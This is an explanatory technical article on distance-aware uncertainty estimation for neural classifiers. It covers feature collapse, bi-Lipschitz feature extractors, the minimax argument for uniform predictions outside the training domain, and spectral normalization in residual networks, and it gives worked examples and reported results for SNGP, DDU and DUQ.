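# Distance-aware training: spectral normalization, bi-Lipschitz feature extractors and single-pass uncertainty

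## Feature collapse and the idea of distance awareness

Distance-aware training is a group of techniques that make a neural network's uncertainty score rise the further an input lies from the training data. They constrain the network during training so that distances between its internal representations follow distances between its inputs. The score is then based on how far a new input's representation lies from those of the training examples. One pass through one network gives both the prediction and the score, whereas the established alternative runs several networks and compares their answers. Groups at Oxford and Google published the main methods from 2020 onwards, mostly for classifying images.

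A neural classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, written h, turns an input x into a vector of numbers h(x), its features. The output layer, or head, turns the features into one score per class. In the standard design the output layer holds a weight vector w_k for each class k, and the class score, or logit, is the inner product w_k·h(x). The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

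p_k = exp(w_k·h(x)) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h(x))

Practitioners usually read the largest of these numbers as the model's confidence.

### What softmax confidence measures

With two classes the formula reduces to p_1 = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s = (w_1 − w_2)·h(x). The decision boundary is the set of feature vectors with s = 0, where each class gets probability one half, and the size of s is proportional to the distance from that boundary. At s = 2 the confidence is 0.88. Making the same feature vector five times longer raises s to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. The calculation does not use the location of the training features, so an input can lie far from both the boundary and every training example, and the standard output layer will still give it high confidence. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) build their method on this observation in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty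 via Distance-Awareness*.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved an extreme version of this for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an incoming value t. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and acts on each as a linear map plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually stays in one region. The logits then grow linearly with α, as does the gap between the largest and the others, so the softmax confidence tends to 1. This happens for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common repair for overconfidence, does not change the limit.

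The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. The unbounded case also has a remedy that adds fairly little computation. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class in the output layer prevents the effect. The harder problem for distance-aware training lies in the features themselves.

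### Kinds of uncertainty and how researchers score them

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source unlike the training data. For a network trained on handwritten digits, a picture of a coat is OOD, while a new handwritten 4 is in-distribution. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses the same setting to separate two kinds of uncertainty. A digit that looks halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The coat should produce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data.

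A softmax output can express the first kind, because a network trained on overlapping classes learns to output intermediate probabilities. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) tested the second by training networks on a mixture of clear and deliberately ambiguous digits and then feeding them images of clothing. Softmax entropy, which is high when the class probabilities are nearly equal, separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. On clothing it took arbitrary values, and the same OOD input could get high entropy from one network and low entropy from another that differed only in its training run.

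The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features. Researchers also define epistemic uncertainty differently. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, some mean disagreement between models, some mean the range of models that could still explain the data, and some mean how well the training data support a prediction. Distance-based methods fit the last definition. More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the usual description. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the deployment distribution reduces it, but a single observation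 obtained another way resolves it.

Researchers usually avoid the dispute by testing whether an epistemic uncertainty score can pick out OOD inputs. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that good detection does not establish that the epistemic estimate is correct, and that even a perfect estimate may not detect OOD inputs well.

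The usual measure of OOD detection is AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5. If a model trained on digits has an AUROC of 0.9 against clothing images, a random clothing image gets a higher score than a random digit nine times in ten.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to its labels for a thousand images and gets 800 right, the gap is 10 points. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps, so the result depends somewhat on the bins. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that predictions are informative, since, as Liu and colleagues note, a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated.

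The standard of comparison for both measures is the deep ensemble, a set of networks, commonly five, that start from different random weights and train separately, and whose predictions are averaged. If five digit classifiers predict five different digits for the coat, the average is spread out and the uncertainty is high. Training, storing and running five networks takes five times the compute and memory of one, which single-pass methods try to avoid. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard in 2026, but note that the ensembles' lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

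### How features collapse

Replacing the softmax score with a distance between features fixes misplaced confidence only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, which ordinary training does not guarantee. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) gave the name feature collapse to the failure in which a network maps clearly different inputs, including OOD ones, to nearly the same features.

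Their toy example shows why an accurate classifier can still suffer from feature collapse. Each input consists of two numbers, x_1 and x_2, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of x_1, occasionally flipped at random. The best possible classifier ignores x_2. A feature extractor that has dropped x_2 treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), and every later calculation gives the same result for both, even though 1000 is roughly a thousand standard deviations from any x_2 in the training data. Whether this is a fault depends on what x_2 is. A doctor would want to know about an extreme medical reading, but it is correct to ignore the temperature on a distant planet. We cannot tell which case applies from the labels alone, and forcing the network to represent x_2 may make accurate classification harder.

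Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give a second, visual demonstration of the distortion in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two round clusters of points in the plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost to a single line and mapped a marked point from an empty region onto one of the classes. A constrained network kept the points in roughly their original arrangement.

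The same paper also reports results on real images, with CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) as training data and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as the OOD source. One classifier with a distance-based output layer reached 93.6% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.498, which is chance level. With a constrained feature extractor it reached 95.7% and 0.959. The two versions also used different architectures, VGG-19 and a Wide ResNet, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. The unconstrained version does not always fail so completely, since a second classifier had an AUROC of 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. The first result still shows that a network can classify well while its distances are useless for detection. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) makes the same point with a toy problem on which the networks performed equally well,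 so test accuracy alone could not show which had collapsed.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that collapse is the expected outcome when all the training data come from one domain, such as X-rays. It models training as a compromise between compressing the input and predicting the label. Since every training image is an X-ray, the features that mark an image as an X-ray do not help to predict the label, and the optimal compression discards them. The proof assumes complete compression, which real training may not reach. In the paper's experiments, however, classifiers trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits as familiar when the detection threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

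With unaltered features from a network pre-trained on varied images, only 0.9% of inputs from foreign domains went undetected across the benchmark, but 79.7% of unfamiliar classes from within the domain went undetected. Preserving more information in the features therefore did not ensure that they kept what was needed to detect those classes.

Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how much of the trouble with OOD detection comes from collapse. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five small image datasets in turn and used the other four as OOD data. Softmax entropy reached a mean AUROC of 0.884, well above chance, though it supposedly cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. A density fitted to the features raised this to 0.926. They attributed the gain of 0.042 to softmax confidence being high in the wrong regions, and the remaining 0.074 needed for a perfect score to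 overlap between training and OOD features. The second figure assumes that the fitted density was accurate, since any error in it would also count as overlap. In a separate experiment with a network pre-trained on the large ImageNet collection, overlap nearly vanished, though the training tasks were different and included satellite images and flowers. Collapse is thus a matter of degree, and both pre-training and constraining distances can reduce it.

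### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The constraint that distance-aware methods aim for has an exact form. A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit on how much it can stretch the distance between two inputs. It is bi-Lipschitz if there is also a limit on how much it can shrink that distance. For a feature extractor h, the condition is that positive constants L_1 and L_2 exist such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

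L_1·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L_2·d(x, x′)

Here d is a distance between inputs and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector in feature space. With L_1 = 0.5 and L_2 = 2, two inputs at distance 10 must have features between 5 and 20 apart.

The lower bound prevents collapse, because the features of x and x′ cannot coincide when d(x, x′) is large. The upper bound prevents oversensitivity, so slight pixel noise cannot move an image's features far and make a familiar input look unfamiliar. Mukhoti and colleagues call these two properties sensitivity and smoothness, respectively.

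An upper bound alone does not prevent collapse. The constant function, which sends every input to the same point, satisfies it for any L_2. The map that keeps x_1 and drops x_2 never increases a distance, so it satisfies the bound for any L_2 ≥ 1, but it sends (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to the same point. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* argues that reducing L_2 can even worsen collapse, because it concentrates the features more tightly around their mean.

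The lower bound is harder to satisfy than the upper bound. Image networks usually compress an input into far fewer numbers than it has pixels. Liu and colleagues accept that this makes strict preservation of distance impossible, so their method aims to preserve it approximately.

### The two moons

Two moons is a toy dataset whose points lie in the plane and form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Researchers train a classifier on it and colour the whole plane by the model's confidence. A plain network with a softmax output is confident everywhere except in a narrow band along the decision boundary, even in empty regions far from both crescents. In the 2020 experiment by van Amersfoort and colleagues, a deep ensemble gave much the same result because its members were so similar that they agreed away from the boundary.

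A Gaussian process predicts a mean and a variance. In a common version, the variance at a point z is 1 − kᵀVk, where V is a fixed matrix computed from the training data and k has one entry, exp(−½‖z − z_i‖²), for each training point z_i. As z moves away from all the training points, every entry of k shrinks towards zero, so the variance rises towards 1 and the predicted class probabilities approach an even split. This increase in uncertainty with distance from the training data is called distance awareness.

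Liu and colleagues trained four versions of a small residual network on a two moons problem with an additional cluster of OOD points. The network with a constrained feature extractor and an ordinary output layer still had high confidence far from the data. So did the network with a Gaussian process output layer on unconstrained features, especially near the OOD cluster, because the features there had already collapsed. Only the network with both changes had low confidence away from the moons.

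The two-dimensional example makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. Pearce and colleagues object that a problem this simple gives a deep network no real features to extract, and that scaling up a training point is the easiest way to create an outlier in the plane but a poor model of an unfamiliar photograph. Their softmax results on images support this objection. The two moons experiment is better evidence of how the two changes depend on each other than of how much either helps on real data.

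The three main methods, DUQ, SNGP and DDU, differ in nearly every detail of training and scoring, but each constrains a feature extractor to preserve distances and computes uncertainty from distance or density among the features. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) still follows this approach. It starts from the problem of feature collapse, assumes the same double inequality and adds a new output layer.

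## The argument for distance awareness, and the choice of distance

The bi-Lipschitz condition is worth imposing only if uncertainty should increase with distance from the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gave a decision-theoretic argument that it should, which Liu and colleagues restated in 2022. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion or settle which distance to use.

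### The minimax argument

The argument needs a way to score probabilistic predictions. A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the model predicts the true probabilities. ECE is not a rule of this kind, but the Brier score is. If the model gives class k the probability p_k and the correct label is y, the Brier score is

Σ_k (p_k − 1[k = y])² = 1 − 2p_y + Σ_k p_k²

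where 1[k = y] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct 70% of the time. A model that predicts 0.7 for it has an expected loss of 0.42, while a model that predicts 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.545.

The risk of a model, S(p, p*), is its average loss over every input it may meet, where p is the model's prediction and p* the true label distribution. Some of those inputs lie outside the training domain. Training data come only from inside it, so even an infinite amount of them says nothing about the labels outside. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the prediction with the lowest risk in the worst case:

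min over p of max over p* of S(p, p*)

The maximum is taken over every p* that agrees with the true labels inside the domain. They describe this as a game in which the model moves first and an opponent, usually called nature, then picks the p* that is worst for the model.

Inside the domain the opponent has no choice, so the best strategy is to use what the model has learned. Outside it the opponent can pick the worst label for each input separately, so we can solve the problem one input at a time. By the formula above, the worst label is the class the model gave the smallest probability, p_min, and the loss is 1 − 2p_min + Σ_k p_k². With K classes, p_min is at most 1/K and the sum of squares is at least 1/K, so the worst-case loss is at least 1 − 1/K, and only the uniform prediction achieves it. With ten classes the uniform prediction has a loss of 0.90 whatever the label is. Putting 0.99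 on one class gives a loss near zero if that class is correct and 1.98 if it isn't.

The two parts combine into a single rule:

p(y | x) = P(x in domain) · p_model(y | x) + P(x outside domain) · 1/K

If a ten-class model gives a label a probability of 0.95 and the input has a 60% chance of being in the domain, the rule gives that label 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. Liu and colleagues prove that the same rule is optimal for a broad family of losses, including the log loss that most classifiers train on.

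Liu and colleagues concede that the uniform answer is conservative. It rests on the assumptions that the true label outside the domain is always the worst one for the model, and that confusing any two classes is a serious mistake, as it would be for a model that chooses between cancers with different treatments. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has a truck class, may be given an image of a pickup truck from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. "Truck" is then a sensible answer, but the minimax rule gives it a probability of only 0.1. If every test input comes from the same source as the training data, the worst case never arises, and they regard distance from the decision boundary as the more suitable measure of uncertainty.

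### From domain membership to distance

The rule requires the probability that an input lies in the training domain. Liu and colleagues infer that the model must represent the input's distance from the training data well, and they call this distance awareness a necessary condition for optimal uncertainty. The proof doesn't show that distance is necessary, because any reliable test of membership would be enough. For example, van Amersfoort and colleagues note in a footnote to their 2020 paper that a plain binary classifier, given samples of the OOD data, can learn to separate them from the training data. Such a classifier doesn't use distance. Distance becomes attractive when there are no such samples and the model has to assess an unfamiliar input from the training points alone.

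The proof also assumes that the two domains don't overlap, so each input is either inside or outside the training domain. The optimal prediction therefore jumps from the model's answer to the uniform one at the border, and the proof doesn't require uncertainty to rise gradually.

A gradual rise follows more naturally from assuming that the true function is smooth. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) considers a true function and a learned one with the same Lipschitz bound L. Over a distance d from the nearest training point, each can change by at most L·d, so the error can grow by at most 2L·d. The opponent here is much weaker than in the minimax argument because it can no longer choose any value just outside the domain.

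Making the model smooth does not give the same protection. Barbu and Mou (2021), in *The Compact Support Neural Network*, object that a function can change slowly and still reach arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. They replace the units before the output layer with ones that compute max(R − ‖z − w‖², 0), where z is the incoming vector and w is a learned centre. Such a unit outputs exactly zero outside a sphere around w, so the whole network outputs zero for features outside a bounded region. This is close to a direct membership test, but it still depends on the features, since an OOD input with the same features as a training image falls inside the same sphere.

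### Mean distance and nearest distance

The formal definition of distance awareness has two parts. A model is distance aware if some summary u(x) of its prediction, such as the entropy or the variance, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, X_IND))

where v is a monotonic function and d(x, X_IND) measures how far x lies from the training domain X_IND. In the 2022 paper d is the mean of d_X(x, x′) over training inputs x′, where d_X is a distance suited to the data. In the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues it is the mean of the squared distance.

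The mean is a poor choice. For inputs on a line with training points at −5 and +5, the following table gives three candidate distances at a training point, the middle of the empty gap and a point just beyond the data.

| Distance from the training data | x = 5 (training point) | x = 0 (empty gap) | x = 6 (just beyond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean squared distance | 50 | 25 | 61 |
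| Distance to the nearest training point | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Every point between −5 and +5 has a mean distance of 5 from the training data, so a model that satisfies the 2022 definition must be as uncertain at a training point as in the middle of the gap. The 2020 version is worse because it uses the mean squared distance, which always equals the squared distance from the data's average plus a constant and is therefore smallest at 0, where there are no data.

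The Gaussian process does not satisfy Liu and colleagues' definition, although they present it as the classic model that does. In this example its variance is 0 at the training point, about 0.63 at x = 6 and almost 1 in the gap. This ordering matches the distance to the nearest training point and contradicts the ordering given by either mean. The flaw is in the definition rather than the method, and later work has replaced that definition. Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026), in *Draining Fictitious Knots*, define distance awareness by the nearest training point, as does *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*. They also allow a geodesic distance, which is measured along the surface on which the data lie rather than straight across empty space.

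Their paper also shows that a score can easily violate the better definition. They study a method that computes an error bound for each input coordinate separately and adds up the results. With training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the bound is correctly zero at both, but it is also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), because each coordinate matches that of a training point. With m training points in n dimensions, the bound is zero at mⁿ points, only m of which are training points. The uncertainty rose in the direction away from the nearest training point at about 85% of sampled test points, and a correction raised that share to between 98% and 99%.

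### Pixels, edits and meaning

The definition does not specify d_X. For sentences, Liu and colleagues want it to measure similarity of meaning rather than the number of changed words. The methods control a cruder distance. Spectral normalization, which limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector, ties feature distances to the straight-line distance between inputs, as Postels, Segu and colleagues note in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). This distance is measured between pixel values for images and, for text, between embeddings, the vectors into which a language model converts its input.

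A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Faint noise that changes every number by 0.05 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8. Repainting a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, perhaps enough to turn a tiny traffic light from red to green, might change 27 numbers by 0.5 each. That moves the image only 2.6, although the change matters far more.

Liu and colleagues discuss both kinds of mismatch. They call it contraction when the distance in meaning is smaller than the surface distance, as with a noisy copy of an image, and expansion when it is larger. Their example of expansion is the word "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence while changing little of its text.

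One argument is that a bound on surface distance still gives some guarantee about meaning. Let ρ be the distance in meaning between two inputs divided by their surface distance. If a network satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition for surface distance with constants L_1 and L_2, then for this pair it satisfies the condition for distance in meaning with constants L_1/ρ and L_2/ρ. With L_1 = 0.5 and ρ = 100, as might hold for a sentence and its negation, the lower constant falls to 0.005, so the features of the two sentences may be very close together relative to their difference in meaning. If two different inputs mean exactly the same thing, ρ is zero and no finite upper constant exists. The guarantee is weakest for pairs whose surface distance and distance in meaning differ most.

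A distance designed for text does not necessarily solve this problem. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, describes a language model whose bound uses an extension of the Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits that turn one string into another. The bound can be used to certify that the model's answer will stay the same if the text is changed by no more than a certain number of edits. But a plain edit count treats inserting "not" and inserting "very" as equally large changes.

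### Irrelevant features

The choice of distance determines which input features matter. In the toy problem from van Amersfoort and colleagues, x_2 has no effect on the label. But with a lower bi-Lipschitz bound of 0.5 on straight-line distance, a network must place the features of (1, 1000) at least 500 away from those of (1, 0), so it will flag (1, 1000) as uncertain whatever x_2 represents.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues find it natural to prefer how a generative model would treat this input. Such a model learns the distribution of the inputs, so it would give x_2 = 1000 a very low probability. The minimax argument supports the same conclusion because it assumes the worst labels that could apply outside the domain. High uncertainty is then the right default when nobody knows whether x_2 matters. If x_2 is known to be irrelevant, the high uncertainty is a false alarm. To prevent it, Van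 Amersfoort and colleagues suggest building known invariances into the architecture, as convolutional networks do for shifts in an image's position.

Irrelevant features can also obscure relevant ones. If an input has 3,000 irrelevant features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the squared distance between two ordinary inputs is about 6,000, with a standard deviation of about 155. Shifting one relevant feature by five of its standard deviations adds only about 25, which is well within the normal variation.

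Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured a similar effect in four networks trained on ImageNet. They scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a class average relative to how widely the training features spread in each direction. When they kept only the feature directions most useful for a given OOD dataset, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the OOD data, and the 32 directions that helped most with one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others. The experiment shows that the best distance depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which practitioners rarely know in advance. It does not test whether a distance constraint helps, because the networks had none.

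### Teaching invariances with AugMix

Data augmentation can supply the missing knowledge. During training the network sees altered copies of each image with the label unchanged, and so learns which alterations to ignore. Liu and colleagues combined the augmentation technique AugMix with their method SNGP, which puts a Gaussian process output layer on a feature extractor with spectral normalization. If augmentation teaches the network a better measure of distance, a distance-based output layer should benefit.

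The table gives the AUROC without and with AugMix, averaged over ten training runs. The name before the slash is the training set and the name after it is the OOD set.

| Model | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 → 0.958 | 0.893 → 0.923 | 0.799 → 0.814 | 0.795 → 0.798 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 → 0.978 | 0.902 → 0.927 | 0.835 → 0.855 | 0.797 → 0.797 |
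| SNGP | 0.960 → 0.976 | 0.902 → 0.925 | 0.846 → 0.870 | 0.798 → 0.798 |

AugMix improved detection in the first three columns, but the ordinary network gained about as much as the distance-based ones. Better features in general could explain these gains just as well as a better distance. In the last column, where the unfamiliar images are also photographs of everyday things, AugMix made no difference to either distance-based model.

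The gains were larger on corrupted test images, such as noisy or blurred ones. AugMix raised SNGP's accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 test set from 79.3% to 87.1% and lowered its ECE from 0.099 to 0.026. Liu and colleagues point out that these images lie close to the augmented training examples, so the test favours AugMix. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, AugMix raised SNGP's accuracy from 55.3% to 66.4% but did not improve its ECE (0.060 without AugMix and 0.064 with it).

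On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process layer did no worse without spectral normalization than with it, whether or not AugMix was used. Liu and colleagues see augmentation and spectral normalization as complements. Augmentation gives a stronger guarantee near the training data, in directions an expert has chosen, while spectral normalization gives a looser guarantee everywhere and needs no expert. Spectral normalization is therefore most useful for data such as genetic sequences, for which good augmentations are hard to design.

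### Keeping information without fixing a distance

A network can also avoid feature collapse without a distance constraint, by keeping more information about the input than the labels require. Postels and colleagues treat methods that do this as a separate family. Some add a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the input from the features. Others use contrastive training, in which the network learns to tell individual images apart. Invertible networks keep all the information about the input until the final classification step, because every earlier layer can be run backwards.

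These methods avoid committing to a distance in advance, but any score based on distance between features still needs one. For example, the map that sends (x_1, x_2) to (x_1, x_2/1,000,000) is invertible, so it loses no information, but it places (1, 0) and (1, 1000) only 0.001 apart, and a distance score would miss the difference. Contrastive training usually relies on augmentations, which also require choosing what to ignore. A decoder that minimises squared pixel error still uses pixel distance.

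The domain feature collapse theorem of Yang and colleagues states in exact terms what ordinary training discards. It splits an input into domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of x_d and determine the label within the domain. Training then minimises

I(x; z) − β·I(z; y)

where z is the learned representation, β sets the trade-off, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Storing anything about x_d increases the first term without improving the second, so the minimum has I(x_d; z) = 0.

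The tests used eleven datasets that each cover a single domain, including satellite images, leaf diseases and playing cards. The summary results leave out one outlier, a set of rock photographs. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 with a softmax score accepted 38.9% of images from foreign domains. The paper's abstract reports that a medical classifier accepts 53% of handwritten digits, but the figure in the detailed results is 38.2%, and 53.0% is the average over eight foreign datasets. A network trained contrastively with class labels still accepted 32.9% of foreign images when it used a nearest-neighbour score.

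Yang and colleagues never measured the mutual information, so their experiments do not confirm the theorem directly. They infer from poor detection that the representation kept little domain information, but they concede that a score may fail to use information that is present. Their results suggest that this happened. On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, replacing the softmax score with Mahalanobis distance cut the acceptance rate for foreign images from 38.9% to 16.2%. The representation must therefore have kept a good deal of information about the domain, so the collapse was partial.

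Their remedy uses two feature spaces. A filter first rejects images that are too far from their 50 nearest training images, using features from DINOv2, a network pre-trained on varied images. A second detector then checks the remaining images for unfamiliar classes, using the trained classifier's features. With nearest-neighbour scores at both stages, the combination accepted 2.5% of foreign images, against 25.8% for the second detector alone. It did not improve detection of unseen classes from the training domain, such as a new kind of leaf disease, and still accepted about 64% of them.

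## Spectral normalization in residual networks

SNGP and DDU combine spectral normalization with residual connections to preserve distances between inputs. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can increase these distances, and residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, keep them from shrinking to zero. A short proof shows that this combination preserves distances, but almost no network trained this way satisfies its assumptions. DUQ uses a gradient penalty instead of spectral normalization.

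### Estimating and limiting the spectral norm

A typical layer computes a(Wx + b), where W is a weight matrix, b a fixed vector and a an activation function such as ReLU. Adding b leaves distances unchanged and ReLU never increases them, so the layer can stretch a distance by at most the spectral norm of W. Computing every singular value at each training step would be slow. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate only the largest one, by power iteration. The algorithm keeps a vector v of length one for each matrix and does the following at every step:

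1. Compute u = Wv and divide it by its length.
2. Compute a new v = Wᵀu and divide it by its length.
3. Take λ = ‖Wv‖ as the estimate of the spectral norm.
4. If λ exceeds the limit c, replace W with cW/λ. Otherwise leave W alone.

Each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates.

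Suppose W has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its singular values are √45 ≈ 6.708 and √5 ≈ 2.236. Starting from v = (1, 0), the first round of power iteration gives u = (0.6, 0.8), then v = (0.781, 0.625), and estimates the largest singular value as 6.672. The second round gives 6.708. If c = 7, the matrix doesn't change. If c = 0.9, every entry is multiplied by 0.9/6.708. The rows become (0.402, 0) and (0.537, 0.671), and the singular values become 0.9 and 0.3.

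The estimate never exceeds the true spectral norm, so a rescaled matrix can end up slightly above the limit. Rescaling after the first round would have left a norm of 0.905. Liu and colleagues found that one round per training step was enough. The weights change little between steps and v carries over, so the estimate keeps improving during training.

### The proof for a residual block

A residual block computes h(x) = x + g(x), where g contains the block's layers and the term x travels along a shortcut connection. Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor α, with α below 1. The triangle inequality then gives both bounds:

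‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖x − x′‖

Liu and colleagues adapted this argument from earlier theory in their 2020 paper. Their 2022 version also allows α = 1, but the lower constant is then zero and collapse is possible. For example, the block with g(x) = −x maps every input to 0.

If g is the rescaled matrix above, with a norm of 0.9, the proof guarantees that the block multiplies distances by between 0.1 and 1.9. The actual range is 1.26 to 1.86. The block reaches the lower limit of 0.1 only if g reverses the difference between two inputs and scales it by 0.9, as g(x) = −0.9x does.

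Usually g has several layers. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of theirs, so two layers with a limit of 0.9 each give α = 0.81. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of the field, proves this product rule and the corresponding rule for sums. The bounds of successive blocks also multiply, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth.

| Limit α on each g | Range for one block | Range for ten blocks |
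|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.35 to 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.001 to 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.0000000001 to 613 |

With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, two inputs 10 apart may have features 0.01 or 577 apart. The network is formally bi-Lipschitz in both cases, but no practical distance score would separate the inputs in the first case.

### Why the shortcut is essential

Spectral normalization only limits how much a layer can stretch distances, so it does not prevent collapse by itself. In the example above, it reduced the smaller singular value from 2.236 to 0.3, so the layer now shrinks distances in that direction instead of stretching them.

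In the toy problem with one relevant input, x_1, and one irrelevant input, x_2, the shortcut preserves distances that a spectrally normalized layer alone can lose. A layer that outputs (0.9·x_1, 0) has a spectral norm of 0.9 and maps (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to the same point. If the same layer is the g of a residual block, the block outputs (1.9·x_1, x_2), and the two inputs remain 1000 apart. To remove x_2, g would have to output −x_2 in the second coordinate, which requires a spectral norm of at least 1, and spectral normalization keeps it below 1.

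The limit also rules out useful functions. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, note that a residual network of this kind cannot represent even y = −x. Liu and colleagues warn that a small c pushes each block towards the identity, which leaves the network little ability to learn, and they relax the limit in practice.

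### Where the guarantee lapses

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, SNGP uses c = 6. DDU uses c = 3, chosen by cross-validation. If a block has two convolutional layers with c = 6, the product rule gives α = 36, and the lower constant 1 − α is −35. Distances are never negative, so the lower bound holds trivially. Liu and colleagues recommend trying values of c from 0.9 upwards and keeping the smallest that preserves the original model's accuracy. This procedure does not ensure that c stays below 1.

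SNGP's experiments on genetic sequences and text depart further from the theorem, so it cannot explain the results on either. For genetic sequences, Liu and colleagues set c = 10 in a network with one convolutional, one pooling and one dense layer, and no shortcuts. For text, they used BERT, a pre-trained language model, with c = 0.95, but applied the bound to only one dense layer near the output. They left the transformer layers alone because they found that pre-training already preserved distances well and that more regularization might harm the model.

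Even with every c below 1, the proof requires h(x) to have as many dimensions as x, since otherwise x + g(x) is undefined. Image networks reduce the dimension, and *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz function is continuous and never sends two inputs to the same output, and a classical theorem of topology rules out such a function from n-dimensional space into a lower-dimensional one.

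They also describe how to find pairs of distant inputs whose features nearly coincide. A Wide ResNet-28-10 turns a CIFAR image of 3,072 numbers into 640 features, so at any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small step of length ε changes the features only by an amount proportional to ε². After C/ε such steps, the image has moved a distance of about C, but the features have moved by an amount proportional to C·ε, which approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

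The theorem covers all possible inputs, but a detector only needs to separate the inputs it receives. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that distances can be approximately preserved even after a large reduction in dimension. Such results typically concern a fixed, finite set of points, so they do not establish whether distances are preserved for OOD inputs that nobody has collected.

**Downsampling and pooling.** Convolutional networks shrink an image in stages, often by moving the filter two pixels at a time, and the shortcut must shrink it by the same factor. The usual shortcut uses a filter one pixel wide with the same step, so it reads only one pixel in each 2 × 2 patch. DDU averages all four pixels instead. Averaging still discards information, since a patch with the values 1, 0, 0, 1 has the same average as a patch with 0.5 everywhere.

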